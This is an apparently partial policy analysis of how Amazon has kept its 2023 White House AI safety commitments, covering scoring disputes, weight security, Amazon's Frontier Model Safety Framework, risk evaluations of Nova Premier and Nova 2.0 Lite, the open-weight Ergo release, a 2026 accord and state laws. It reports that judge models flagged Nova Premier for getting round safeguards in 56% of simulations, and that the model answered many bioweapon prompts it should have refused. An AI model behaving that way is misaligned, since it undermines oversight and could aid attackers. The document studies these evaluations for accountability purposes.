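Amazon earned all three of its information-sharing points through membership of outside bodies. It got one for joining the consortium, as all 16 companies did, and the other two for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. One of those two requires a company to have shared non-public information, but the evidence for Amazon is only that it belongs to a forum where companies share information. The cited source, Amazon's July 2024 update, gives no example of anything Amazon told the other members. If the researchers had applied their criteria strictly, Amazon would have scored 19 of 30, or 63.3%.

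The point for weight security is doubtful for a different reason. The researchers' criteria require controls that protect the company's own models, and general cloud security does not count. The only source for the point is *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, a 2024 post about how AWS protects its customers' models and data. The post describes the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath AWS's rented computers, which is meant to prevent AWS staff from accessing anything a customer runs on them. It does not mention Titan or Nova.

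Amazon may well keep its own models on the same system. But preventing cloud staff from seeing a customer's data would not stop someone on Amazon's model team from copying weights they are allowed to use. AWS did let customers lock out their own staff by running a model in an isolated environment called an enclave. At the time, enclaves worked only on ordinary processors, not on the specialised chips that large models need, though AWS had announced plans to change this. Without the weight-security point, Amazon would score 19 of 30 overall and zero on the third commitment.

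Amazon's score for internal red-teaming is sound, but the source cited for it is weak. The researchers require internal tests to cover misuse, societal risks and national security, and they denied Salesforce the point because they could not tell whether its 19 exercises did. For Amazon, they cite the July 2024 update, whose account of testing Titan does not mention national security. The Nova report would have been better evidence. AWS published the update five months before releasing Nova, yet the researchers cite it, alone or with another source, for nine of Amazon's 20 points.

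The next table shows how much each change matters.

| Change to the scoring | Amazon's points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| Leave out audio | 19 of 29 | 65.5% |
| Credit external red-teaming | 21 of 30 | 70.0% |
| Leave out audio and credit external red-teaming | 20 of 29 | 69.0% |
| Treat the two bounty indicators as alternatives | 20 of 29 | 69.0% |
| Require evidence of what Amazon shared with other companies | 19 of 30 | 63.3% |
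| Require evidence on the security of Amazon's own weights | 19 of 30 | 63.3% |

Combining the changes that favour Amazon gives 21 of 29 (72.4%), and combining those that count against it gives 17 of 29 (58.6%). These figures cannot be compared with the published ranking, because the same changes would alter other companies' scores too. Given this range, "about two-thirds" seems a fair summary of Amazon's result, and the decimal place adds little useful precision.

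### Whether disclosure is a fair test

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues still think it appropriate to judge companies by what they disclose, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that relying on companies' own publications makes the comparison fairer, since each company can raise its score by publishing more.

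Companies have good reason to keep some information secret, particularly about model weights. An employee who knows how a company detects insider theft can more easily avoid detection, and a detailed account of where the weights are and who can reach them would help an outside attacker. Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness about weight security could undermine it. They add that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government or another company. Amazon's zeros for insider threats, access to weights and sharing information with government could all have such innocent explanations.

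The researchers respond that companies could disclose more without harming themselves, since at least one company met each weight-security indicator. Those companies revealed little. Anthropic met the indicator on insider threats because its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. OpenAI met the one on access by naming and describing the service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Neither disclosure looks like much help to a thief, and Amazon could probably publish something similar about Nova.

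But if a company can earn a point with a sentence or two, the point is weak evidence of security. The weight-security scores are best read as a measure of what companies are willing to say about their security.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the missing results of adversarial testing, because Amazon promised to publish them. If the commitments cover Nova, this is the only one of the ten zeros that is fairly direct evidence of a broken commitment. The right to withhold findings on dangerous capabilities would excuse only some of the missing results.

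Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, partly to find out whether companies changed their behaviour or were already doing what they promised. This cannot be determined from the scores. For example, Amazon's only weight-security point depends on the Nitro System, which had been in use since 2017.

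## What Amazon did and said in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This did not cancel the 2023 commitments, which the first companies had made three months before Biden issued the order. Amazon still cited the commitments in an email to the Brennan Center later in January 2025.

Amazon's main safety documents from 2025 and 2026 refer to promises newer than the White House commitments. In February 2025 Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it presented as consistent with commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its later evaluations of its own models cite promises it announced at the Paris summit in February 2025. Neither the framework nor the evaluations mention the White House, although Amazon had cited its White House promise on red-teaming in the technical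 report on the first Nova models. The newer documents are still relevant to the 2023 commitments because they cover many of the same topics and fill several gaps in Amazon's earlier disclosures.

### A rule for releasing models

The 2023 commitments set no level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. Amazon's framework sets three, which it calls Critical Capability Thresholds. A model crosses one if it can do any of the following:

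- **Weapons:** give expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what public research or tools offer, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** help someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them, again beyond what public tools allow.
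- **AI research:** replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Before releasing a frontier model, Amazon promises to measure the model's maximum capabilities in these areas. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. If they don't, it will not release the model until it finds better ones. The testers report any model that crosses a threshold to the head of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders make the final decision. Amazon also promises to publish information about the evaluation when it launches the model.

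METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon among twelve developers that have published frontier AI safety policies. Amazon's thresholds are high because they include the words "reliably" and "fully", so a model could give an attacker a good deal of help and still fall below them. No one outside Amazon can block a release. Self-replication, one of the five risks in the first White House commitment, has no threshold of its own.

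### The evaluation of Nova Premier

In July 2025, Amazon published its first full evaluation under the framework, covering Nova Premier, then its most capable model. Unlike the earlier Nova report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* includes results, some of them unflattering.

To test Nova Premier on biological weapons, Nemesys Insights, one of the firms that had tested the first Nova models, wrote 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts graded each answer without seeing the others' grades. Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Amazon reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that about 72 prompts had that mark. The direct answers averaged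 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the weapons threshold for biology. The finding is fairly uncomfortable for Amazon, which declared the model safe to release, but it rests on limited evidence. Amazon's framework defines an uplift study as a controlled trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. Nemesys instead had experts grade the model's answers, so this could not show how much the model would help a real attacker. Amazon called the analysis exploratory and promised more rigorous studies.

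Amazon's own security staff tested Nova Premier for cyber risks by trying to get it to write malware that would escape detection and to find unknown flaws in older versions of open-source software. They judged its refusals and filters good enough. On 40 public hacking puzzles, Nova Premier solved no more than its predecessor, Nova Pro, although it had more security knowledge.

Amazon tested the model's ability to do AI research with engineering tasks from RE-Bench, a machine-learning research benchmark. It also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed, with access to realistic tools. It used a panel of judge models to check for behaviour such as getting round safeguards. The panel flagged such behaviour in 56% of the simulations, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold, but gave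 no examples of it.

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, checked transcripts from six RE-Bench tasks and logs from the simulations. It found that Nova Premier's solutions either did not work or were materially worse than the reference solutions, and agreed that the model was below the research threshold. It also noticed that Amazon's content filters had been running during the simulations, and recommended repeating some tests without them in case the filters had hidden what the model could do.

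The cyber tests had the same problem. In one hacking puzzle, a filter stopped Nova Premier before it produced working attack code, and Amazon treated this as reassuring. But the framework's first stage is supposed to measure a model's maximum capability, and a test with the filters on measures the model and its safeguards together.

### The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer model that Amazon describes as one of the most capable in its series. The paper's results on five biology and chemistry tests show how the models changed.

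| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Finding the error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Correcting biology procedures, open-ended | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the last test, so both newer models beat them. Krishna and colleagues give all of these figures but do not comment on the comparison. The human studies matter more because doing well on written questions is much easier than carrying out an attack.

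Nemesys ran a far larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys judged the model to be below the weapons threshold overall, but found "a meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological part, where the model improved the scientific and technical side of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of the topic. Outside testing therefore led to changes in one of Amazon's products, which was the purpose of the first White House commitment.

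However, Amazon did not publish the size of the uplift, the number of participants in each part of the study or how the comparison worked. The Nova Premier report described a weaker study in much more detail. Amazon could reasonably withhold details that would help someone plan an attack, but it is hard to see how the overall size of the uplift would help them.

Amazon also tested the model on Hack The Box, a platform of realistic practice networks, first letting it work alone and later pairing it with a person. The only improvement Amazon found was marginal and in cloud security. Amazon names no outside tester for cyber risks in either evaluation.

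METR again reviewed the AI research results and found the model below the threshold. It based this finding mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, along with information meant to rule out severe underestimates of the model's abilities. Krishna and colleagues write in their introduction that external reviewers agree the model is "safe for public release", but METR's printed statement covers only the threshold for automated AI research.

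Together, the two evaluations largely provide the kind of adversarial testing results that Amazon left out in 2024. They do not cover bias or discrimination, which the 2023 commitments also mention, because the framework deals only with severe risks.

### Weight security, outside reports and watermarks

In October 2025 Amazon answered a long questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima process, through which AI companies describe how they manage risks. Several questions closely match the 2023 commitments, so Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is close to a progress report on them.

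Amazon did not directly answer the questions about whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats and how it limits access to unreleased model weights. It referred readers to its framework instead. According to the framework, Amazon monitors employees' access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns, and a security team investigates possible risks. Engineers and data scientists can reach model systems and data only if they belong to an approved group and log in with a hardware security token. Amazon updates group membership according to people's jobs.

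Amazon had scored zero on both points at the end of 2024, two months before it published the framework. Its rules on access would probably now earn the point. It is less clear whether its measures against insider threats would, because Wang and colleagues wanted evidence specific to Nova and Amazon describes monitoring across the whole company. Amazon's examples of sensitive resources are code, internal web pages and design documents, not model weights. Some of these measures may well have existed before 2023, so they are better evidence of Amazon's practices than of the commitments' effect.

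Amazon told the G7 process that it continues to invest in bug bounties that "encourage and reward security experts". It did not specify in that answer whether people could earn a reward for showing that a model behaves unsafely when its software is working normally. Its framework does describe a procedure for handling reported safety incidents, including successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

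Amazon said its speech model, Nova Sonic, adds an invisible watermark to audio, as Canvas and Reel do to images and video. Amazon received the audio point in the 2024 scoring only by default, and there is now some evidence to support it. The report came out before Nova 2 Sonic, so it does not show whether the newer model adds a watermark. Amazon also said users can check whether content came from Nova, but did not specify which models its detection tools cover.

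### What Amazon shared, and with whom

Amazon's evidence on information sharing still consists mostly of memberships. In its framework, Amazon commits to sharing signs of attacks on AI models, and ways of responding, through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. In one answer in the G7 report, it lists the forum, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and CAISI (the renamed US AI Safety Institute) among the organisations it works with, but doesn't say there what it has told any of them.

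There is a more concrete example from June 2026. According to New Zealand Star's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior Trump administration officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models before the government imposed new restrictions on them. The second White House commitment envisioned companies sharing information on risks with the government, but it is not clear that this covered risks in a competitor's products.

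Amazon also sells Anthropic's models. Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before the model returned to Bedrock. The July 2023 text sets no separate duties for companies that host other developers' models, so Amazon arguably did more here than it had promised.

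### Ergo and the promise on weights

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model Amazon developed itself. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

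Releasing Ergo did not break the third commitment, which covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Amazon had to guard Ergo's weights against theft and leaks until it published them, but the commitment lets each company decide whether to publish its weights.

Amazon can't rely on the same safeguards for Ergo as for its hosted models, because anyone can now obtain Ergo's weights and try to remove its protections. When Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite helped with radiological attack planning, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring, which it can do for a model on its own servers. It cannot impose either on people who run Ergo on their own computers, and it cannot recall the copies. The safety of an open-weight model depends mainly on what the model can do and how well its training resists tampering, so testing before release matters more for Ergo than for Nova.

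Whether the 2023 commitments required that testing again depends on the scope clause, but the case for including Ergo is strong. Ergo scored 65.4% on Amazon's own software engineering test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55.3% (Amazon, 2026). GPT-5.5 is a much later model than GPT-4, which was available in 2023, so Ergo is well beyond the frontier at signing if that is what the clause refers to. If the clause refers to the current frontier instead, Ergo is exempt, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8%.

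Amazon's own framework is easier to apply, because Amazon markets Ergo as a "frontier" model and promised to publish evaluation information with every frontier launch. Amazon doesn't seem to have published a separate risk evaluation like the two for Nova in Ergo's first few days. It may still have kept its promise, because the framework also lets it put the information in the model's ordinary documentation.

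### The slowdown debate and the 2026 accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him, while those of Nvidia and Meta said companies should assess and control the risks themselves. Amazon had interests on several sides, since it develops its own models, rents computing power to other AI companies and had invested $13 billion in Anthropic.

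On 17 September, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," as carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Amazon did not call for a slowdown, but said companies should release models only when they were ready and safe to use, after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards. It warned of risks if the industry did not do this collectively, and said it expected companies to work with governments on suitable protections.

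This is close to the first White House commitment and to Amazon's framework, so it added little new. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reported that in November Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

On 29 September Trump announced a new voluntary agreement with AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four sets of practices:

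1. Internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check that they meet safety requirements and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team to run those controls.
3. An external auditor to verify that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

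The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Like the 2023 commitments, the 2026 accord has no announced means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding".

Six companies signed the accord, including four of the seven original signatories of the 2023 commitments. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection were not among the six. 李 noted that on 17 September it was still unclear whether Trump would invite Amazon to his meeting with AI executives. Deutscher does not explain why Amazon is missing from the list, and its absence alone does not mean that it refused to sign.

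The accord would require more of Amazon than Amazon's own framework does in one respect. The framework has senior leaders review dangerous findings and decide on releases, but it does not provide for a board committee or an outside audit of the controls. Amazon calls Nemesys and METR "independent auditors", but they assessed particular models, while auditors under the 2026 accord would check whether a company's whole system of controls works.

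### What state law now requires

Some of what Amazon promised voluntarily is becoming law for large developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

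New York's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amazon's is far higher. But the laws define "frontier model" themselves, so Amazon's description of Nova and Ergo as "frontier" does not settle whether the laws cover the company.

If they do, the clearest overlap is with the first commitment, in which companies agreed to publish their safety procedures. Amazon has already published a framework, but a legal duty would prevent it from simply withdrawing the document. Incident reporting goes further than the second commitment, which let companies decide what to share. These duties do not cover watermarks or rewards for outside reports of flaws. Amazon would therefore find it difficult to argue that the two laws cover "substantially the same issues" as the 2023 commitments and have ended them.
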